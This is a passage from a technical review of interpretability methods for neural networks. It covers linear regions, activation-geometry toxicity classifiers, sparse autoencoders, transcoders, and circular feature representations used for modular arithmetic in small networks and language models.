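Nanda also objected that every ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, even one with random weights. The existence of regions is therefore not evidence of what a network has learned, and supporters of the polytope lens have to show that regions make the network easier to understand. The comparisons with untrained networks answer this only partly, because they suggest that training moves the boundaries but not that the boundaries are a good guide to what the network does.

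He also disagreed that researchers who study directions must treat the network as linear. In his view, the nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the task is to work out how.

His most specific objection was about transformers, which rescale the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before each block reads it. He argued that rescaling preserves an activation's direction but could move it into a different region, so training should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. The authors found this reasonable and said they had not thought much about the rescaling, but replied that a network could have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. If every boundary passes through the origin, each region is a cone, and rescaling never takes an activation out of its cone.

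*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) notes that the MLPs in Llama 2 and Mistral have no biases. Multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number therefore doesn't change the sign of its weighted sum, so the regions are cones. This removes Nanda's worry for a single MLP, but it also removes much of the reason for preferring regions to directions, since an activation's length no longer affects which region it is in. Length matters again over several layers, because each block adds an output that doesn't depend on the length of the stream it read, so scaling the stream changes the relative sizes of the two terms in the sum.

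### Detecting toxic text

Balestriero and colleagues used this geometry to detect toxic text. They computed seven numbers for each layer. Four describe the share of neurons that are on, giving its average, minimum, maximum and spread across the text's tokens (roughly, words). The other three describe how far each token's activation lies from the nearest boundary. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so each text yields 224 numbers, which they used in a linear classifier to label the text as toxic or not.

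On a mixed set of texts, the classifier reached an AUC of 99.18. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a detector ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The best of six existing detectors reached 82.08. A different classifier, using only the numbers from the first three layers, reached 94.68.

Part of the high score probably comes from the classifier recognising where a text came from. Some of the toxic texts were Wikipedia comments from the public Jigsaw dataset. When the harmless texts included clean Jigsaw comments, the linear classifier's AUC was 89.80. In another experiment, the same numbers could be used to identify which of seven sources a text came from, with an average AUC above 98. But source cannot explain all of the score. On Jigsaw comments alone, a linear classifier trained on a tenth of the labels averaged 86.30 over six kinds of toxicity, and a stronger classifier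 trained on the full set reached 99.88.

The detector is useful, but it gives little support to the idea that regions carry meaning. Its inputs are averages and extremes over thousands of neurons, so they do not identify any particular region. They show that the geometry varies with the kind of text, but not that the model uses this variation. Balestriero and colleagues also describe the MLPs as exactly affine on each region, which is not true of the gated MLPs in these models.

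### Too many regions to study one by one

Balestriero and colleagues remark that each token will almost surely fall in a different region. Even very small models come close to this. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with 256 ReLU neurons per MLP to track nested brackets. Across 220,738 samples, the first MLP produced 67,313 different activation patterns, or about 3.3 samples per pattern, and the second produced 145,834, or about 1.5 samples per pattern. At least 70,930 of the second MLP's patterns, nearly half, must have occurred exactly once, because there were too few samples for more of them to repeat.

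A region that occurs once cannot be checked against other examples, so regions are usable only in groups. Researchers have tried several rules for grouping them.

Black and colleagues grouped regions by activation pattern in GPT-2. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) turns this approach into a method for tabular data and small images. It trains a network with a single hidden layer to imitate a deeper one, clusters the single-layer network's on/off patterns into a chosen number of groups, and fits one linear model to each group. On handwritten digits, the groups separated writing styles, such as upright and slanted, and accuracy nearly matched that of the original network. On tabular data, the method was less accurate than ordinary networks.

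Using more groups allows a closer fit, but it leaves fewer examples for each linear model and makes it easier for noise to move an input into another group. Cheng and colleagues proved a bound for a simplified version of the method, under which going from 10 groups to 150 raises the safety margin an input needs by about half. The groups come from the original network's imitator, and the linear models are fitted mostly to the correct answers in the data rather than to either network's own formulas, so the groups don't describe the original network.

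In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took a language model's activation after the first layer, at the last token of the prompt, and moved it in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They recorded how the final layer's output changed. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the flat stretches stable regions. The outputs of randomly initialised models changed almost evenly along the way, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size.

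Stable regions are much larger than linear regions. In a model with half a billion parameters, moving between two prompts typically crossed one stable boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer alone changed sign. Most linear boundaries therefore made little difference to the output, which makes it hard to treat them as boundaries of meaning.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions follow differences in meaning, but their evidence is thin. In a larger sample, the pairs of prompts with the smoothest changes consistently ended in the same token, even when the texts were unrelated, while the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, an activation probably reflects mostly the current token, so the regions may separate words more than ideas. Similar tests on later layers gave smoother curves, and the Gemma models did not fit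 the pattern.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) ignores the neurons' on/off states and divides the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by location, into as many as 32,000 overlapping clouds of activations. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions in which its members vary. A language model judged whether neighbouring clouds shared a theme. Of 670 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. This fits the idea of Black and colleagues that neighbours have related meanings, but it would be more convincing with a comparison to randomly chosen clouds.

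Shafran and colleagues also steered Gemma's text towards a cloud's theme by pushing activations towards the cloud's centre. By the median score, this worked about twice as well as using a sparse autoencoder's directions, though ordinary prompting worked better still. The centres alone were enough to locate where Gemma represents a city's country or language, but not where it keeps track of the right option in a multiple-choice question. On that task, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the directions inside each cloud.

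### "We're not sure"

Black and colleagues were not sure whether the polytope lens was worth its drawbacks. The main drawback is that a direction may keep its meaning only within a group of regions, so researchers would have to interpret it again in each group. If networks mostly use directions that mean the same thing everywhere, this extra work gains little.

Their doubt still seems right for linear regions themselves. The most practical grouping rules for language models do not use region boundaries. The evidence is better for the broader idea that an activation's location matters as well as its direction.

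Black and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of grouping. A cluster gives each activation a single label, but an activation usually combines several features, and every combination could need its own cluster. In the discussion of the paper, a reader asked how regions could help someone extract what photographs of sunny days have in common and add it to a photograph of a duck. The reply suggested looking for directions in the space of activation patterns, so that several could be present at once, but warned that these directions would probably interact, in which case adding them would not always work.

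## Splitting activations into single directions

Fewer directions than groups of regions are needed to represent combinations of features, because one activation can be the sum of several directions. With 1,000 directions, there are about 166 million ways to choose three.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store features in this way. An activation h is approximately a sum

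h ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

in which the directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for every input, and each stands for one concept. The strengths α depend on the input, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Barez and colleagues spell out what this would allow. The inner product of h with a direction would roughly measure how strongly its concept is present, and adding the direction to h would push the model's behaviour towards that concept. In practice, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, directions can drift between layers and languages, and their strength can saturate.

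The idea comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if gender were one direction. The pattern does not hold for all analogies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, gave the right answer for 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

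Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding many linear features does not show that the rest are linear too. Some features are not linear, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

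Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is instead hard to refute, because finding a non-linear feature doesn't contradict a claim about "some features". They want every claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A model trained on records of Othello games shows why the choice of feature matters, because it represented the board linearly but not in the terms researchers tried first. Linear classifiers that tried to read black and white pieces from its activations were right only 62–75% of the time, while those that looked for "my" pieces and "your" pieces were right 99% of the time.

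Even if the hypothesis is true, infinitely many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations, so each method below adds its own assumption to select one set.

### Perpendicular directions

Principal component analysis assumes that the directions are perpendicular and that the important ones are those along which the activations vary most. It takes the activations for many inputs, subtracts their average and finds the direction of greatest variance. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those already found. This gives an ordered list of at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. The calculation is fast and exact, and no set of k directions reconstructs the centred activations with a smaller squared error than the top k components.

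Suppose a layer with two neurons represents concept A by the direction (1, 0) and concept B by the direction (0.6, 0.8). These unit vectors are about 53° apart. A third of the inputs contain neither concept, a third contain only A at strength 1, and a third contain only B at strength 1.

The principal components of these data point along (2, 1), with a variance of 0.178, and (1, −2), with a variance of 0.133. The first is parallel to the sum of the two concept directions, and the second to their difference. The table compares the reading on each component, measured from the origin, with the strengths a method would give if it had found the true directions.

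| Concepts present | Activation | Sum component | Difference component | Strengths of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1, 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0, 1 |
| both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 0 | 1, 1 |

The sum component has the same value for A and for B. The difference component is 0 when both concepts are present and when neither is. Together, the two components reconstruct every activation exactly, but neither represents a concept. No other pair of perpendicular directions could match both concepts, because the concepts are 53° apart.

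Under superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so PCA cannot give each feature its own component. Variance can also be a poor guide to importance, because much of the information in an activation matters only in certain contexts. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which principal components did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and at steering a model's text towards them.

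Independent component analysis looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, and the directions don't have to be at right angles. Its classical form still finds no more directions than the activations have dimensions. It showed no advantage over sparse autoencoders in early comparisons, though Liu and Han reported in 2026 that a better implementation roughly matches them.

### Groups of neurons

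Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation assumes that features only ever add up. In Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, the version for MLPs starts from a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token of text, and approximates it as

A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a weighted combination of neurons. Each column of Y gives the strength of each feature on one token. These strengths are zero or positive, and zero means the feature is absent. The entries of Z can be negative, because neurons in modern MLPs can have negative activations.

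The algorithm starts from random numbers and updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared error. With Y fixed, finding the best Z is an ordinary least-squares problem. With Z fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of Y by a positive factor, so no entry changes sign. At every step, it keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each column of Z and sets the others to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature can therefore involve at most about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons. Multiplying a column of Z by the MLP's second weight matrix gives the direction that the feature writes into the residual stream.

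Nonnegativity alone does not determine the right directions. In the two-neuron example, the neurons' own axes also reconstruct every activation with nonnegative strengths, since B is 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of the other. The rule on Z would favour these axes, because each uses a single neuron. The method limits how many neurons make up a feature but not how many features an input uses, so it suits networks that represent each concept with a small group of neurons.

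Shafran and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, using 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts. They extracted between 100 and 400 features per layer. To judge a feature, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the text that activated it most, then write five sentences that fit the description and five that did not. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the sentences that fit. Public sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs did about as well.

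For the steering test, they gave the model the words "I think that" and amplified one feature while it continued the text. They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and they kept the best setting for each feature. On 50 examples, these ratings agreed well with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

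At every layer, the factorised features steered better than both the public sparse autoencoders and small ones trained on the same 200 sentences. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The margin over the public autoencoders needs some caution because their 100 features per layer were a random sample, while the factorised ones came from sentences written to express clear concepts. The small autoencoders had the same data, but Shafran and colleagues found them unstable to train at that size. Steering was also weak in absolute terms. In Llama, the best of five layers averaged 0.45 out of 2 on the combined score for concept and fluency.

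The factorisation shows how neurons combine. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core made all seven day names more likely, raising their logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others.

### Sparse autoencoders

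A sparse autoencoder assumes that each activation uses only a few directions from a long list. It takes activations x from one place in the network, most often the residual stream, and passes them through an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Here z lists the strengths, and each column of D, the dictionary, is a direction. The dictionary is commonly several times longer than the activation. Training adjusts both matrices on a large body of text to minimise

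‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. Counting the active directions would measure sparsity more directly, but small changes to the weights almost never change the count, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The columns of D are usually fixed at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to compensate.

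In the two-neuron example, this objective separates A from B. A dictionary that contains their true directions rebuilds each single-concept activation with a total strength of 1, while the principal components need 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34. No dictionary can rebuild these activations exactly with a total below 1, because arrows whose lengths add up to 1 can reach a point at distance 1 only if they all point straight at it. An encoder can compute the correct strengths, shown in the last column of the table, by reading A with the weights (1, −0.75) and B with (0, 1.25). The reading weights for A differ from its direction (1, 0) because they must cancel B's contribution.

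The method can fail by the same arithmetic when A and B nearly always occur together. Their joint activation (1.6, 0.8) has length 1.79, so storing it as a third direction adds 1.79 to the penalty, compared with 2 for using A and B. The sparse autoencoder then has an entry for the combination, even if the network handles the two concepts separately.

Real sparse autoencoders have further problems. When tuning is poor, 10–50% of the dictionary may almost never activate. The encoder computes its strengths in one step, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that a slower search for each activation may find better ones. Results also depend on the random starting weights. According to Barez and colleagues, two runs on the same data often share fewer than half of their features, and the shared ones are mostly frequent and clear. If the dictionary were a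 list of the network's own features, two runs ought to agree much better.

### Sparsity against accuracy

λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. For an activation that contains only A at strength 1, the best reading z minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. The reading is 0.95 with λ = 0.1 and 0.8 with λ = 0.4. Researchers call this reduction shrinkage. A concept with strength at or below λ/2 gets a reading of zero, so λ = 0.4 removes every concept with strength up to 0.2.

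Newer designs avoid most of the shrinkage. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each direction and leave any strength above it unchanged. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error remains, because an autoencoder limited to 32 active directions cannot fully capture an activation with 40 features. Barez and colleagues report that improvements in error and sparsity do not reliably lead to better performance on practical tests.

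The trade-off between error and the number of active units can differ greatly even within one model. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained 32 transcoders, each with 49,152 units, on the MLPs of an image generator. The transcoders for text had an error of 0.1–1.1% with 23 to 394 units active per token, while those for image patches had an error of 4–30% with 82 to 605 units active.

### Feature splitting

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one direction that activates on the word "bank" in any sense, while a larger one might have separate directions for investment banks and river banks. This effect, called feature splitting, can clarify a mixed feature, but it can also replace a useful general feature with many detectors for particular words.

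Enlarging a dictionary can replace a general feature with more specific ones. Suppose two breeds of dog have the activations (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). A dictionary with room for one direction would use (1, 0), a general "dog" feature, and leave a squared error of 0.09 for each breed. With room for two, it can give each breed its own direction and have no error, so the general feature disappears although both breeds share it. Even a dictionary with room for "dog" and a separate breed feature would gain nothing by using them, since their strengths would add up to 1.3, compared with 1.04 for a single breed direction.

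Feature absorption is a partial version of this. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that activates on words starting with S but not on "short", because the direction of a separate feature for "short" includes part of the general feature's direction. Anyone using the general feature to detect words starting with S would miss such cases without warning.

Shafran and colleagues argue that splitting reflects real structure in the model. When they factorised their features again with smaller and smaller values of k, features for single days merged into features for parts of the week and then into a "day of the week" feature. In a wider test on Llama, general features promoted 46% of the words that their specific features promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen pairs. This suggests that the model builds specific concepts out of shared neurons. It does not show that any particular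 dictionary size is the right one, so the researcher still has to choose.

### From activations to computation

All three methods so far describe the activations but not the step that produced them, and better training would not remove this limitation. If two MLPs with different weights gave the same outputs, a sparse autoencoder trained on those outputs would find the same dictionary for both.

Transcoders are an attempt to answer this objection. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and has to predict the MLP's output y. It minimises

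‖y − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = ReLU(Wx + b)

so the only change from a sparse autoencoder is that the encoder reads what goes into the MLP while the error concerns what comes out. Each unit now has a direction that it reads and a direction that it writes. In interpretability tests, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that the units scored higher on average than those of sparse autoencoders, and recommended that researchers switch to transcoders for MLPs. Reconstruction was sometimes worse, but a linear path from input to output alongside the sparse units fixed this.

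Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested transcoders and sparse autoencoders on a model whose true units they knew in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active for each token. This forced each neuron to specialise and made every MLP output a sum of 8 known directions. They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder, each with 8,192 units, on one layer and found the learned direction closest to each true one. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error (0.01 versus 0.038).

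The sparse autoencoder had the easier task, since it received the activations it had to rebuild and could have learned the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues think it instead learned directions that were convenient for rebuilding the output but did not match the mechanism. The transcoder had to predict the output from the input, which ruled out many such solutions. It also did better at other sparsity settings. The test model is very small, though, and its design fits what both methods assume. Even so, a similarity of 0.709 leaves much unrecovered.

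Transcoders also let researchers trace a computation through several layers. A unit's direct contribution to a unit in a later layer is its activation times the inner product of the direction it writes and the direction the later unit reads. An attribution graph maps these contributions for one prompt, from the input words to the predicted word. To compute it, researchers freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values on that prompt and add correction terms for the transcoders' errors, so the graph reproduces the model's activations on that prompt exactly. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not explain how the model produced them.

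Without corrections, how closely the outputs match the original's depends on the model. Barez and colleagues cite an 18-layer language model in which the version with cross-layer transcoders chose the same most likely next word as the original on only about 50% of prompts. Units in these transcoders can write to several later MLPs. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), replacing all 12 MLPs of the image model CLIP with transcoders preserved its top choice 90.2% of the time and lowered its accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%. These figures measure only outputs, so they would not reveal a memorised shortcut like the one in Olah's toy example.

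### How much of a transcoder is neurons

Stepan Shabalin, who co-wrote the 2025 paper that recommended transcoders, has since published much less favourable results. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many units were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same reading and writing directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the share of all unit activations that came from these "neuron features" ranged from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

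To find out which units describe the MLP's computation, they compared Jacobians, the matrices that give the effect of small changes in a layer's input on its output. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone reached about the same value, and all other units together only about 0.05. Most of what the transcoder got right about the local computation was therefore already visible in the neurons.

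Training with different random starting weights led to a similar result. As the transcoder grew from 32,000 units to a million, the number of units that appeared in two separate runs rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. At most transcoder sizes, more than half of the repeated units were neuron features.

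They also built a simpler replacement for the MLP from its most active neurons and a trained linear correction. Its reconstruction error was much higher than the transcoder's, yet it kept the model's predictions closer to the original than the transcoder did. Some of a transcoder's gain in reconstruction accuracy therefore comes from parts of the MLP's output that hardly affect the model's behaviour.

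Transcoders still have some advantages. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder unit responded most strongly to the phrase itself, which almost no neuron did. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, while the transcoder had a unit just for "red" that combined a few neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses units like these. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes around each input, and they did not test how well the transcoders predict the effect of larger interventions.

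## Features that need more than one dimension

Each unit of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder represents one direction. A direction can show how strongly a concept is present, but some concepts also have an internal order. The days of the week repeat, so Sunday should be as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Seven points can be spaced this way on a circle, which takes up two dimensions, but not on a line.

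### When a feature can be split

Two coordinates do not make a two-dimensional feature, because they may be two separate features that someone has plotted together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a way to tell the difference. They call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

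- The groups are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Such a feature is separable.
- The feature combines two kinds of input that never overlap, and on one kind b is always zero. Such a feature is a mixture.

Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

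The separability index S is the minimum, over all rotations, of the mutual information I(a; b), the number of bits that a reveals about b. If S is near zero, some rotation makes a and b nearly independent. The mixture index M is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin flat band. The band can have any direction v and position c, and its half-width is ε (0.1 in the paper's tests) times the points' typical distance from its centre line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

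Latitude and longitude always occur together, so they are not a mixture. Engels and colleagues treat them as independent, which makes S zero and gives two one-dimensional features. The independence is only approximate. Nearly all towns beyond 50° south are in South America, so real places would give a small positive S.

Dog breeds fail the other condition. Suppose each of ten equally common breeds has its own axis, and a dog scores 1 on its breed's axis and 0 on the rest. The nine breeds other than poodles all fall in a thin band around zero on the poodle axis, so M is 0.9.

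If seven equally common days are spaced evenly around a circle, the two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits of information under every rotation, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. A thin band can contain at most two of the seven points, so M is 0.29. Under a strict reading of the original definition, the days would still count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the probability. The days are therefore irreducible only to a degree, which Engels and colleagues concede may be subjective.

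They also revise the superposition hypothesis to allow for such features. In their version, an activation is a sum of a few irreducible features from a very long list, and each feature has its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to all the others. They prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the size of the layer. For features of up to k dimensions, however, the exponent in their guarantee shrinks by a factor of k², so it is a quarter as large for two-dimensional features. If this guarantee is close to the true limit, a network can fit more features by using as few dimensions as possible for each.

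### Adding on a circle

A circle is useful for arithmetic that wraps around. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day n can be placed at the angle 2πn/7. Four days after Saturday is 5 + 4 = 9, and the angle 2π·9/7 is one full turn past 2π·2/7, so it gives the point for day 2, Wednesday. If the days were on a line instead, the network would have to detect that 9 is past Sunday and subtract 7.

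The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and two identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Saturday is at (−0.223, −0.975), and a shift of four days is at (−0.901, −0.434). The angle-addition identities give cos(a + b) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and sin(a + b) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, so the result is at (−0.223, 0.975), which is Wednesday's point. To pick an answer, the network takes the inner product of this point with each day's point, which for day c equals cos(a + b − c). The inner product is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other days.

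A matrix can only add up weighted inputs, so it cannot compute the products. Neurons that square their totals can, because (x + y)² contains 2xy, and subtracting (x − y)² removes the other terms and leaves 4xy. In the example, the two squares for cos a cos b are 1.262 and 0.460, and a quarter of their difference is 0.200. Two squaring neurons therefore compute one product, and eight are enough for all four products.

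### What small networks learn

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that let an MLP with one hidden layer add two numbers n and m modulo p, meaning that it outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Each neuron adds two waves and squares the result:

(cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂))²

Here k is the neuron's frequency, the number of times it goes around the circle as n runs from 0 to p. The square contains a wave in n + m with phase φ₁ + φ₂, plus a constant and unwanted waves in 2n, 2m and n − m. The neuron's output weight for each answer q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The waves in n + m from all neurons then add up at the right answer, while the unwanted waves have random phases and mostly cancel, more completely as neurons are added.

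Gromov then trained such networks with ordinary gradient descent. The weights became periodic and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The trained phases cancelled the unwanted waves better than random phases. Gromov's formula also works with ReLU neurons, but it needs more of them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same structure in a network with 512 ReLU neurons trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The two numbers share input weights in this network, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal and the output phase should be twice the input phase, which is what they found. With shared weights, the waves in 2n and 2m no longer cancel, but the right answer still scores highest. For example, with squaring neurons at all three frequencies for seven days, Saturday plus four gives Wednesday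 a score of 2.5, Thursday (2 × 5 modulo 7) and Tuesday (2 × 4 modulo 7) 0.75, and the other days −1. The paper also proves that the frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of whether a network uses its circles. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all additions modulo 113. It memorised these first and only learned to add unseen pairs after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. The trained network relied on five frequencies, and its map from the 512 MLP neurons to the answers used almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

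Removing these ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network worse than guessing, while keeping only these ten halved its error. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activation of each of 433 neurons with a formula in sines and cosines of one frequency, and the error rose by only 3%. The network needs several frequencies because on any one circle of 113 points, some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's score of 1. On the circle for a second frequency, that wrong answer is usually far from the right one.

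### The same circle, two algorithms

Finding a circle does not show how the network uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which makes it in effect an MLP. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but only the network with ordinary attention used the angle addition described above, which they call the Clock algorithm.

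The other network used an algorithm they call the Pizza. It averages the points for a and b, which gives a point at the angle (a + b)/2, or directly opposite, at a distance |cos((a − b)/2)| from the centre. The network then doubles the angle, which needs absolute values but no products, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The score for an answer c is

|cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c)

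This score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For days of the week, Monday plus three days would score only 0.22, compared with 1 for the Clock, because the two points lie almost opposite each other and their average is near the centre. Zhong and colleagues checked for this dependence by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in the MLP-like network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

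The choice of coordinates can also hide a circle. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use nearly every frequency, and so have no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the frequencies are sparse after a change of coordinates that represents each nonzero number by an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴. Multiplying 2 by 4 adds the exponents to give 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, the remainder of 8. Multiplication is therefore addition on a circle of exponents.

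It is less clear how widely the single-frequency pattern holds. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that if a squaring network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and separates right from wrong answers by the widest possible margin, each neuron must have a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron does not always produce this pattern. The shape of the waves also varies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks tend towards square waves, while He and colleagues found almost perfect cosines in theirs.

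### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features in language models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder cannot represent a circle with a single dictionary entry. If n of its directions are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, reconstructing a point halfway between two neighbours takes a total activation of 1/cos(π/n), which is 1.41 for four directions and 1.05 for ten. More directions lower the sparsity penalty, so a large dictionary tends to cover the circle with many similar directions. When Engels and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on points from a circle, its ten directions spread out around the circle.

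They therefore grouped dictionary directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups. Three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. A ranking that combined S and M placed the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another ranking rule placed the months 105th, so the indices narrow the search, but someone still has to inspect the shapes. In Mistral 7B, the method found circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

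To test whether models use the circles, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. The table shows how many each model answered correctly.

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 represents the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in its activations, but it does no better than guessing on sums such as "two days from Monday". A circle in the activations therefore doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it. Llama and Mistral can do these sums, although both fail when the sums are written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

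For the intervention, Engels and colleagues reduced the activation at the word for the day to its top five principal components. They fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with each day at its own angle. They then moved the activation to the point for another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change to match the new day. To measure this, they subtracted the logit (the model's raw score) of the new answer from that of the original, so a negative result means the intervention succeeded.

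In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this change had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. For weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58, which typically makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the old one. Engels and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the plane they had found from the dictionary, and the difference was −2.01, which makes the new answer about 7 times as likely. The dictionary's plane transferred better between layers. When they applied it at layer 6, the difference was −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect there (0.029).

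The second result matters more because the plane came from general text, before anyone had chosen the weekday task. Both experiments show that the circle carries enough information to determine the answer. One weakness of replacing activations is that averaging away everything else leaves the model in an unusual state. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle.

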